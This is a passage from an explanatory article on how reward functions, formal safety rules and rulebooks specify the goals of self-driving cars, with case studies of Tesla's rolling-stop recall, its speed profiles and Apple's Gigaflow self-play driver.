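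Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but reject the conclusion that designers should settle for a lenient reward. The penalty that helps a policy learn would have to grow as the policy improves, but what people want from a car does not change with its skill. They suggest writing the true reward with a risk tolerance fit for real roads, then starting training with a small collision penalty and raising it step by step to its true value, so that the final policy is trained on the right objective. A designer could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. This seems right in principle, but they leave a practical demonstration to future work.

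In the repair test, repairing only the reward at the start of training produces a parked car. Repairing only the skill works better than one might expect, because a completed trip scores higher than a crash in every row of the table, so even a bad reward encourages a policy that can arrive safely to do so. For example, Cornelisse and colleagues built simulated cars to serve as traffic for testing other software. Each car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road, so a car that hit something once and still arrived scored more than one that stayed put. Yet after training, an average of only 0.44 percent of the cars in each test scenario collided.

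That is still about one crash every 30 minutes of driving, and under a penalty of 8 million points these cars too would score higher by staying parked. The lenient reward also remains dangerous whenever the car cannot arrive safely. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car whose road is blocked by an obstacle. If the reward penalizes every second of delay, a long enough wait lowers the car's score more than a collision does, and driving into the obstacle becomes the better choice. More skill would not help this car, because it is already choosing correctly under the reward it was given.

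### Why driving rewards are hard to write

The designers of these rewards were capable researchers. Knox and colleagues call much of their work excellent and give four reasons why designing a reward function for driving is so difficult.

Driving affects many things at once, and a reward has to combine them all into one number. Even a single term can go wrong. A natural way to reward progress is by the share of the route completed, but this gives a car that always stops exactly halfway the same total score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather have a trip cancelled than be left halfway to work. Obeying the law is harder to score because the penalties for breaking it include fines, lost time and occasionally prison, and there is no obvious way to convert these to a common unit.

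"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" suggests expressing every term of the reward function in money. American regulators already value deaths this way, using a "value of statistical life" that the Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone costs $11.60, which a designer could weigh directly against fuel and the passengers' time. This would at least make the weights easier to debate. But the value is based on what people are willing to pay to reduce risk, and designers would still have to decide whose willingness should count.

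Choosing a reward is also difficult because passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators want different things from the same car, and the balance between their interests varies from place to place. An ideal reward might have to differ by region, or take the region as an input.

Knox and colleagues also found no established method for measuring how well a reward matches what the affected people want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces one, a score for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. The paper warns that the score can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe.

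Finally, much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at the end, perhaps an hour after the decisions that mattered. This delay slows learning and tempts designers to shape the reward.

Designers can't evaluate a reward directly, so they judge it by the policies it produces. They write a first version, train a policy, watch it drive, adjust the weights and train again. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. This trial and error catches gross errors, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes. But it also fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one length of training and one set of roads. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues confirmed experimentally that a reward can be overfitted to an algorithm and its settings. They also watched experts design rewards and found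 that they tended to judge how good each action was in each situation. Because reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over a whole drive, rewards that looked sensible for individual steps specified the wrong task overall.

Knox and colleagues think it is fine to adjust a reward after watching a policy when the change is to shaping terms that the designer keeps separate, or when the policy's behaviour makes the designer realise that they had wanted something else.

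### A simpler reward at larger scale

If shaping is the problem, the obvious remedy is to remove most of it and train more. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tried this in CARLA in their paper *CaRL*. They gave their policies the true positions of everything nearby, so the policies did not need perception, and compared their reward with that of Roach, a popular earlier system. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules calculate at each moment.

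Some policies they trained on Roach's reward learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car standing there collects the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red much longer than green, and a car that waits through the green phase soon gets another long red one. Most policies eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light.

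CaRL's reward pays only for completing the route:

reward per step = (percent of route completed in the step) × (penalty factors) − T

Each penalty factor is 1 when the car drives properly and falls towards 0 when the car speeds, follows too closely or strays from its lane. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and deducts T = 1 point. Because a car can earn at most 100 points over the whole route, it cannot earn extra by waiting.

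Jaeger and colleagues trained five policies for each combination in the table below and tested them on routes of 1 to 2 km with several dangerous situations. The driving score, out of 100, combines route completion with deductions for infractions. The mini-batch is the number of recorded steps that the algorithm averages over for each update.

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
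|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The shaped reward worked better at the usual mini-batch size but failed almost completely at the larger one. On many routes the policies learned to stay still, because the shaping, which was meant to get cars moving, also rewarded stationary cars for their position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger mini-batches reduce the random variation that otherwise helps a policy escape such local optima.

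The difference between the two best results, 38 and 34, is within the spread between training runs. CaRL's main advantage is that large mini-batches let many simulators run in parallel, which allows much more training. Going from 10 million to 300 million steps raised its score from 31 to 64. A planner with hand-written rules still scored higher, at 73, but it had advance information about each dangerous situation, which a real car wouldn't have. The experiment covers one shaped reward and one learning algorithm, so it doesn't show that shaping always fails at scale.

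The simplicity of CaRL's reward is also questionable. It includes a factor for distance from the centre of the lane, which Knox and colleagues count as shaping. Jaeger and colleagues kept it because policies trained without it drove anywhere on the road surface, regardless of lanes. On nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, they had to add a bonus for surviving to the end of each 15-second scene, because cars otherwise drove aggressively to finish the route early. They got their best results there by adding separate terms for speed, comfort and distance from other cars, weighted as in nuPlan's scoring. The score rose from about 91 to 93 or 94, though they also doubled the training. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same reward made driving worse, because cars there start from a standstill and could collect the extra reward without moving.

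CaRL also fails the parked-car test. A crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, and staying parked earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues chose the small penalty deliberately, so that policies early in training would not be punished for starting to drive. They require only that the best possible drive under the reward is also the best under the benchmark, a much weaker condition than ranking all drives correctly. That condition is enough for a policy that can always find the best drive, but their policies could not always find it, and no real car can on a blocked road or in thick fog.

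Scale alone will not close this gap soon. At CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h, its 300 million training steps amount to roughly 137,000 km, about a sixth of the distance an American driver covers between police-reported crashes. A policy that drove as safely as people do would probably finish such a training run without a serious crash to learn from.

### Rewards since the audit

The habits that Knox and colleagues described have persisted. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed added their reward terms together, some with weights set by hand, and that none adjusted the reward to the driving context. The usual safety term was a flat penalty, the same for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Several papers left out comfort. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every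 step without a collision among the terms in use, which a parked car would also earn.

Rewards from 2026 vary widely. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) sums about a dozen terms with hand-set weights. A collision subtracts 500 points, but a car that stands still loses at least 5 points a step for missing its target speed, so waiting 100 steps loses at least as many points as a crash, unless the simulator ends the drive first. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by penalty factors, much as CaRL does, and keeps most of those factors at 0.1 or above so that a car driving badly still gets some reward for moving forward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) draws the basic value of its collision penalties at random between 0 and 1, so the penalties can be tiny.

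Simpler rewards have not always worked better. In *CAR-VLA* (2026), which fine-tunes a model that has already learned from recorded driving, a basic reward lowered the driving score from 88.5 to 87.2 because the car made more progress at the expense of everything else. Adding more terms raised the score to 90.3. *CARE-Drive* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled test, with the same starting policy and the same amount of training. Adding a progress term raised the score by 0.1 points, and doubling the term's weight erased that gain. Extra terms may be safer in such systems than in CaRL's experiments, because a policy that can already drive is less likely to get stuck standing still.

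Abouelazm and colleagues doubt that designers can run the eight checks by hand in anything as complex as real traffic, and call for software that searches for situations in which a reward goes wrong. They also question whether weights are the right tool. No one has found a principled way to say how many points of comfort equal a point of safety. People who write traffic law instead write rules and decide which one takes priority when two conflict.

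## Formal driving rules and Tesla's rolling stops

Drivers have a legal duty to leave enough room to stop, but the law rarely specifies the distance in metres. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, tried to specify it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

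They wanted a proof of safety because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. By their figures, human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they expected the public to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that rate at 30 mph would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

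RSS starts from the duty of care, a principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. No car can rule out every crash, because other cars may surround it on a multi-lane highway and drive into it. A car could avoid ever being in that position only by staying parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require only that the car never cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. They express five common-sense rules mathematically, the simplest of which is not to hit anyone from behind. Others include not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

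### The formula for following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind is still accelerating when this happens. The smallest safe gap between them is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_acc × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a_acc)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
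|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the car behind | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| v_f | Speed of the car ahead | 25 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| a_acc | Hardest acceleration of the car behind during its response time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Weakest braking of the car behind after its response time | 5 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it starts to brake, 12.75 m in the example. By then it is going 26 m/s and needs another 67.6 m to stop. The car ahead stops in 39.1 m, so the gap must be at least 12.75 + 67.6 − 39.1, or about 41.3 m.

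Under RSS, the situation is dangerous once the gap falls below this distance. The car behind may keep accelerating within its limit for the response time, and then it must brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it does, it cannot hit the car ahead. In the worst case the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped, so if it is large enough at the end, it was large enough throughout. The same argument applies to every later dangerous situation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of these car-following rules in a theorem prover, a program that checks every logical step.

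The proof covers only the planner. The formula takes the speeds and the gap from the car's perception, so it does not protect a car that fails to recognise what is in front of it.

### What the assumed braking decides

The car behind cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake, so someone has to choose a value for b_max. The table keeps everything else in the example the same. The last column shows how many cars an hour one lane could carry if each were 5 m long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

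| Assumed braking of the car ahead | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 28.3 m | 2,700 |
| 8 m/s² | 41.3 m | 1,940 |
| 10 m/s² | 49.1 m | 1,660 |
| No limit | 80.4 m | 1,050 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a trade-off between soundness and usefulness in setting the maximum braking assumed for the vehicle ahead. A larger value makes the proof hold in more real situations, but it also makes the car more defensive. With no limit, the car treats every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and normal traffic becomes impossible.

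A low value also has a drawback, because the gap can be too short to prevent a collision. Suppose a car keeps the 28.3 m gap from the first row and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². If the following car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only 5 m/s², it hits the car ahead at about 41 km/h.

Part of the choice of b_max is factual. Engineers could record thousands of emergency stops and count how many exceed each value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 100 exceeds 6 m/s² and 1 in 10,000 exceeds 8 m/s². Raising b_max from 6 m/s² (the first row) to 8 m/s² (the second) would then remove 99 percent of the stops that the proof does not cover, but reduce the lane's capacity by 28 percent. Engineers cannot determine from recordings whether the added safety is worth the lost capacity. Choosing b_max therefore requires both a prediction about how hard other cars will brake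 and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

This makes the repair test hard to apply, because the code is the same whether the engineers made a factual mistake or knowingly accepted a risk, as it was with Uber's braking delay. Suppose a car built with the value 6 hits one that braked at 8. If its engineers believed that no car brakes harder than 6, better measurements would have led them to a larger number. If they knew that some do and accepted the risk to keep traffic moving, better measurements would not have changed their choice.

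An outsider also cannot tell the accepted risk from b_max alone, because it depends on the other parameters too. In the last example, if the car behind does not accelerate and also brakes at 8 m/s², it stops with almost 16 m to spare. An engineer can get the same gap by being lenient about one parameter and strict about another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the parameters, since the parameters determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that RSS as a whole permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and that the boundary between the two depends on what a particular society accepts.

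### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

A car also needs a way to handle conflicts between rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues propose ranking the rules. They were engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the parts maker Aptiv.

In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that scores how badly an outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. The rule for a 45 km/h speed limit, for example, counts how long the car was above 45. Rulebooks use scores instead of yes-or-no rules because a car sometimes has to break a rule, and should then break it as little as possible. The rule for collisions with a person measures the energy transferred to the body, so braking lowers the score even when the car cannot avoid the collision, an incentive that Uber's software in Tempe lacked.

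The rules are partially ordered, so engineers rank some pairs of rules and leave others unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule. If the rankings do not determine which outcome is better, the engineers may choose.

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car that is too close to stop. The next lane is empty, but a solid line separates the two lanes. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses it.

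A cyclist who is merely slow is a harder case, adapted from one that Censi and colleagues work through with a stationary obstacle. The car can follow the cyclist, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the line to leave plenty of room. None of these causes a collision, but each breaks one lower-ranked rule.

| Path | Too close to the cyclist | Stuck behind the cyclist | Over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
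| Follow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the three rules are unranked, the rulebook allows any of these paths. If the engineers rank leaving room for the cyclist above getting past, following becomes better than squeezing past. If they also rank getting past above not crossing the line, crossing becomes the best of the three. These two decisions put all three rules in order. When another car is coming the other way, crossing would break the rule against collisions, so the self-driving car waits behind the cyclist.

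The ranking doesn't require anyone to decide how many points a crossed line is worth. This is an advantage over the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined, in which enough progress could outweigh a crash. But under a strict ranking, no improvement on a lower rule can justify even the smallest breach of a higher one. If the middle rule counted seconds of delay, the car would cross a solid line to save a single second. The table avoids this by treating "stuck" as a yes-or-no matter, but the ranking then needs a numerical threshold, because someone has to decide how many seconds behind a cyclist count as stuck.

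Censi and colleagues bring back weights more openly, by letting engineers merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In one experiment, a car had to change lanes near an intersection, and its path depended on the weight the researchers gave to sharp turning.

Uncertainty causes a similar difficulty at the top of the ranking. Every trip carries some risk of collision, so if the highest rule counted any risk at all, the best plan would always be to stay parked. A usable rulebook has to say which risks are small enough to ignore. RSS does this by assuming a limit on how hard the car ahead will brake.

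### What engineers have adopted

nuTonomy used rulebooks in its own cars. According to Censi and colleagues, the production code had about 15 rules for a limited operating area. They estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Only human safety had a fixed place, at the top. They considered the order of everything below it open to discussion.

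Mobileye's model has spread further. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts it to driver assistance, where a human drives and the system brakes gently and early to keep a safe gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites a software library for it and a study that calibrated its parameters on recordings of everyday driving. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, takes a similar approach and lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that developers of such safety models must consider.

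Calibrating on recordings of human driving is a practical way to get numbers, but it makes current driving habits the standard by default. Recordings show how closely people follow each other, and a regulator may think that people follow too closely.

### Dilemmas and ordinary driving

Public debate about which values to build into self-driving cars has often focused on much rarer choices. The Moral Machine, a survey website that MIT researchers opened in 2016, showed visitors a car that was certain to kill someone and asked them to choose the victims. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most people preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied by region.

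Critics such as the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argue that these dilemmas hardly ever occur, and that ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view, raise more important questions. The survey also tells people exactly who will die, whereas a real car can only estimate probabilities. A car that detects the danger early enough to compare possible victims can usually brake instead.

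Censi and colleagues disagree, and write that a self-driving car has to solve such problems in a split second. But their experiment gives the critics some support. To create an unavoidable collision, they had to present the planner with two vehicles that appeared from nowhere about 12 m ahead of a car going 9.5 m/s, and they limited the car's braking to 3.5 m/s². With twice that braking, the car would have stopped in about 6.5 m.

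When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the engineers ranked collisions for which the car would be at fault above the rest, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher speed, which made the crash worse. Whether a car should put avoiding blame ahead of reducing harm is a serious question, but few cars will ever face that choice. Every car on a highway constantly has to choose a following distance, which the Moral Machine did not cover.

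### The rolling-stop recall

Tesla's treatment of stop signs shows what can happen when a company writes an ordinary driving rule exactly and deploys it in cars. On October 20, 2020, Tesla released a function called "rolling stop" to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises. The function let a car pass through some intersections without stopping.

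NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have switched the function on. The intersection had to be an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign, and every road entering it had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to be going slower than 5.6 mph, have a sufficient view, and detect no relevant moving cars near the intersection and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If all seven held, the car rolled through at 0.1 to 5.6 mph, and otherwise it stopped completely.

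Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function and agreed on January 20 to disable it with a software update. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function, though the filing does not include how often cars had used it.

This is the clearest case so far in the repair test. The cars recognised the stop signs and did what Tesla had specified. A better world model would not have made them stop, and might have made them roll more often by improving their view of the intersection. Tesla fixed the problem by changing only the specification.

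Tesla may not have considered the specification a mistake. TechRadar's *54,000 Tesla EVs recalled as full self-driving mode ignores stop signs*, citing the Associated Press, reports that rolling stops are illegal everywhere. Many people make them anyway, and Tesla offered them as an option. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that there were "no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear.

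The dispute was partly about facts. The filing lists a possible increase in collision risk, and Musk denied that there was any danger. Two of the seven conditions depend on the car detecting all relevant road users, and a full stop gives it more time to notice someone it has missed. A car with nearly perfect perception would lose little safety by rolling, which would strengthen Musk's argument. It would still be breaking the law, though, because the law has no exception for drivers who see well.

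A year later, both kinds of fault appeared in one recall. Fortune (2023) reported a recall of all 362,758 cars with the test software because they sometimes failed to follow speed limits, did not stop completely, or drove straight on from a turn-only lane. The designers may have chosen to let the cars break speed limits, but they probably did not intend them to ignore turn-only lanes.

### Speed as a setting

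Tesla later applied the same idea to speed. Earlier versions of FSD let drivers set a maximum speed. Version 14, released in 2025, replaced this with five profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, that also affect how often the car overtakes and changes lanes. The release note for Mad Max, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, describes "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, the next most aggressive profile.

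Some owners wanted the old maximum speed setting back. In August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, indicated that the company had no plans to restore it and called it an "anti pattern", according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). Tesla wants the software to learn each driver's preferences instead. Owners, who still have to pay for any speeding tickets, complained that the profiles changed from one update to the next. Some found the Standard profile too fast, while others found that Mad Max sometimes drove below the speed limit.

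American regulators did not respond to Mad Max as they had to rolling stops at stop signs. NHTSA contacted Tesla about Mad Max in October 2025 and said that the human driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic law. That month it also opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas, described in its *ODI Resume* (2025). The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations under FSD, mostly of cars driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla that December, does not list speeding among the violations under investigation.

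The letter did require Tesla to report, for each crash, how the car classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether that classification was correct, and what the car planned to do. This is the evidence needed for the repair test.

European governments have argued about speed more directly. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was the first in Europe to approve FSD, and several countries followed. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Teslas in Europe lack the American profiles. Instead, they have one function that adjusts the car's maximum speed to the surrounding traffic and another, Speed Offset, that allows speeds above the legal limit. An Estonian official told the outlet that speeding remained a concern, but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver stays responsible. Sweden's Transport Administration, however, urged a vote against EU-wide approval unless Tesla disabled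 Speed Offset, according to newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026).

RDW and Sweden disagree partly because they are asking different questions. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* defends the approval by citing more than 1,000 test runs and about 24 million km of driving in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is evidence that cars with FSD rarely crash. Sweden objected to a machine that systematically exceeds legal limits, which a low crash rate does not address.

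In September 2026 a Belgian road-safety group added its own test. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones*, reports that the car averaged 44 km/h where it was speeding. At the time Tesla's software could exceed European limits by up to 50 percent, which would allow 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. The speed alone does not show whether the specification or the perception was at fault. The closeness of 44 to 45 suggests that the car detected the limit and used its margin, but it might also have driven at 44 if it had missed the sign and registered the limit as 50.

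Later that month the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the function was already illegal. Tesla then asked to reduce the margin from 50 percent to 10, and RDW agreed, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (November 3, 2026). The car may now do 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU governments may vote on December 15 on the system, which Tesla has renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has demanded further safety changes first.

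The argument that the driver is responsible does not apply when there is no driver. In October 2026 NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gives the number of cars as about 1,000 and mentions three videos as evidence. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. If the claim is true, the agency will have to find out whether the cars failed to detect that the zones were active or detected it and drove too fast anyway.

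### Who sets the numbers

Engineers can specify much of what a car should aim at, one situation at a time. They can then use mathematics to work out what follows from the rules, but not to choose the values in them, such as how hard the car ahead may brake or how long a car should wait behind a cyclist. The engineers behind RSS and rulebooks agree that they should not make these choices themselves. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate.

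So far, companies have usually chosen how their cars drive, and regulators have reacted afterwards. Tesla's rule for stop signs was in use for 15 months before NHTSA met the company about it. On American roads, Tesla still decides how fast each profile drives, while its customers choose a profile and bear the legal consequences. In Europe, one national authority accepted a 50 percent margin, then a 10 percent margin after other governments and campaigners objected.

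These objections worked partly because Tesla had stated its rules. NHTSA could read seven conditions and reject them, and Tesla could remove the function without retraining the car. If a network had learned to roll through stop signs, from a reward for quick trips or from recordings of drivers who do, NHTSA would have had no list of conditions to read and Tesla would have had no single function to switch off.

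## Driving learned by self-play from a short reward

Tesla's engineers wrote out their rule for stop signs in full, but some researchers specify far less and have the agent learn the rest through practice. In self-play, an agent trains in simulation among copies of itself, so the traffic around it improves as it does. Programs have reached superhuman strength at Go and chess this way, and their designers only had to specify what counts as winning. Driving has no winning condition, so the designer of a driving agent has to specify more.

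*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published experiment of this kind. The experiment used Gigaflow, a simulator built by researchers at Apple, to train a driver without any recordings of human driving.

### How Gigaflow works

Gigaflow represents road users as boxes and roads as outlines instead of rendering images, which makes it fast enough to run 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Its eight maps come from CARLA and have 136 km of lanes in total. The researchers stretched, skewed and mirrored these maps to make 128 variants. In each world, the simulator places up to 150 road users at random and gives each one a destination and up to three waypoints.

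A single neural network controls every agent, including the trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Every 0.3 seconds it receives an agent's speed and position, the nearby lanes and traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of up to 20 other road users. It then picks one of 12 adjustments to the agent's forward and sideways acceleration. It never receives the other agents' destinations, so it has to react to what they do.

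A second network estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its current situation. Training makes actions more likely if they turned out better than this estimate and less likely if they turned out worse. Most driving is uneventful and the estimate is nearly right, so Gigaflow throws away about 80 percent of the recorded steps and learns from those where the outcome differed more from the estimate. This more than doubled the speed of training.

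A full run took less than ten days and covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. Some skills appeared late. On a test highway where an obstruction left one lane open, all the cars merged reliably only after about 90 million km.

### Nine terms with random weights

The reward has nine terms. Jerk, in the comfort term, is the rate at which acceleration changes.

| Term | What it scores | Weight |
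|---|---|---|
| Goal | A point for each waypoint and for the destination | 1 |
| Collision | A penalty equal to the weight plus 0.1 per m/s of speed | 0 to 3 |
| Off-road | A penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | A penalty at each step for each limit on acceleration or jerk that the agent exceeds | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane | Penalties for going against the traffic and for straying from a preferred position in the lane | At most 0.025 and 0.0075 |
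| Velocity | A small reward per second for moving forward along the lane | 0.0025 |
| Reverse | A small penalty per second for reversing | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Stop line | A penalty for crossing the line at a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Time | A tiny penalty per second while moving | 0.000025 |

Where the table gives a range, the simulator draws a new weight for each agent at the start of each run and feeds it to the network as an input. As a result, some agents are cautious, some tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Because no agent can see another's weights, they all have to learn to cope with drivers they cannot predict. The researchers also had up to 5 percent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply at arbitrary moments.

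An engineer can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the network. For example, lowering the stop-line weight makes the car more willing to run red lights. The engineer can therefore change only the priorities, within the range used in training, and see the effect, which isn't possible with most learned drivers. This is close to what the repair test requires.

By the standard that Knox and colleagues applied to older rewards, this one is very lenient. Take a route with four goals and the highest collision weight, and suppose that a crash ends the drive. Completing the route earns 4 points. A crash halfway at 10 m/s earns 2 points for the goals already reached and loses 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4, for a total of −2. If we leave out the small per-second terms, staying parked earns 0, and the indifference point is

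p = (0 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 1/3

On the four-goal route, a car with these weights scores better by driving than by staying parked if it completes more than one trip in three. On a route with a single goal, it must complete more than four in five. For the third of agents whose collision weight is below 1, crashing halfway along the four-goal route scores higher than staying parked. As with the older rewards, completing a route scores higher than crashing, so the network could learn to drive safely anyway.

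Part of the objective is set by the simulated world rather than the reward. In Gigaflow, training discounts a reward by 0.1 percent for every 0.3 seconds of delay, which gives agents a reason to hurry. An agent with 4 points still to collect loses at most 0.13 points by waiting 10 seconds at a red light, but it can lose 1.3 by waiting two minutes, which is more than the largest penalty for running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to 10 seconds in training, so that agents with a high stop-line weight would have no reason to run them.

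The trained agents also wait at much longer lights in benchmarks. By this arithmetic, an agent that maximised its reward would sometimes run a red light. The network seems to have learned to wait at red lights without learning to weigh the delay against the penalty. Goal misgeneralisation usually leads a network to act against its designers' intentions, but here the network did what they wanted while departing from the stated reward.

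### Benchmarks and 17.5 simulated years

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained network on three benchmarks without adapting it to any of them. One of them, Waymax, is a simulator that replays traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. It has no overall score, so they devised one from progress, collisions and off-road driving.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
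| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 |

The benchmarks define good driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, whereas nuPlan's score rewards progress and does not penalise running red lights. A high score on both shows that the driver is skilled, but not that it has the right priorities.

The best-known result comes from a separate test in which the cars drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, before one hit something or left the road. That is more than three times the distance American drivers cover between police-reported crashes. However, the researchers made this test easier than training. All 50 cars in each world ran the same network with cautious weights. They made decisions 15 times a second instead of about three, controlled their vehicles without random errors, and treated their own bodies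 as 10 cm wider on each side than they were.

The car's results among other kinds of drivers are less impressive. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios of 8 seconds each. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the car's fault. The scenarios add up to about 98 hours, so even by this generous count the car caused an avoidable collision about every 20 hours. This rate is not directly comparable with the one from self-play, because Waymax's simulated drivers sometimes swerve into other cars for no reason. But self-play is also unlike real traffic, because the other drivers are copies of the car's own network.

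### How short the reward really is

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe Gigaflow's reward function as "minimalistic". But *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses Gigaflow as an example of laborious reward engineering, citing its "nine individually tuned reward terms" and several kinds of randomisation.

Both descriptions are partly right. The cars learned to merge and use roundabouts without anyone at Apple writing rules for either. "Individually tuned" is slightly unfair, since the researchers chose ranges rather than exact values for most weights. But several of the nine terms, such as those for velocity and lane position, are shaping in Knox and colleagues' sense. The velocity term is there partly to speed up early training. The 10-second limit on red lights is also a design decision about values, though it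 is not part of the reward.

Cornelisse and colleagues used a shorter reward, in which agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. These agents collided in 1.0 percent of scenarios when driving among copies of themselves. They caused a collision in 2.1 percent when driving among replayed recordings of human drivers, and they tended to thread through narrow gaps where a person would wait. Adding half an hour of recorded human driving to the training cut the 2.1 percent to 0.7. The agents trained on the short reward alone were skilled enough to avoid each other, so their higher collision rate among recorded human drivers suggests that they had learned habits that suited only each other.

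### The attempt to repeat it in Tartu

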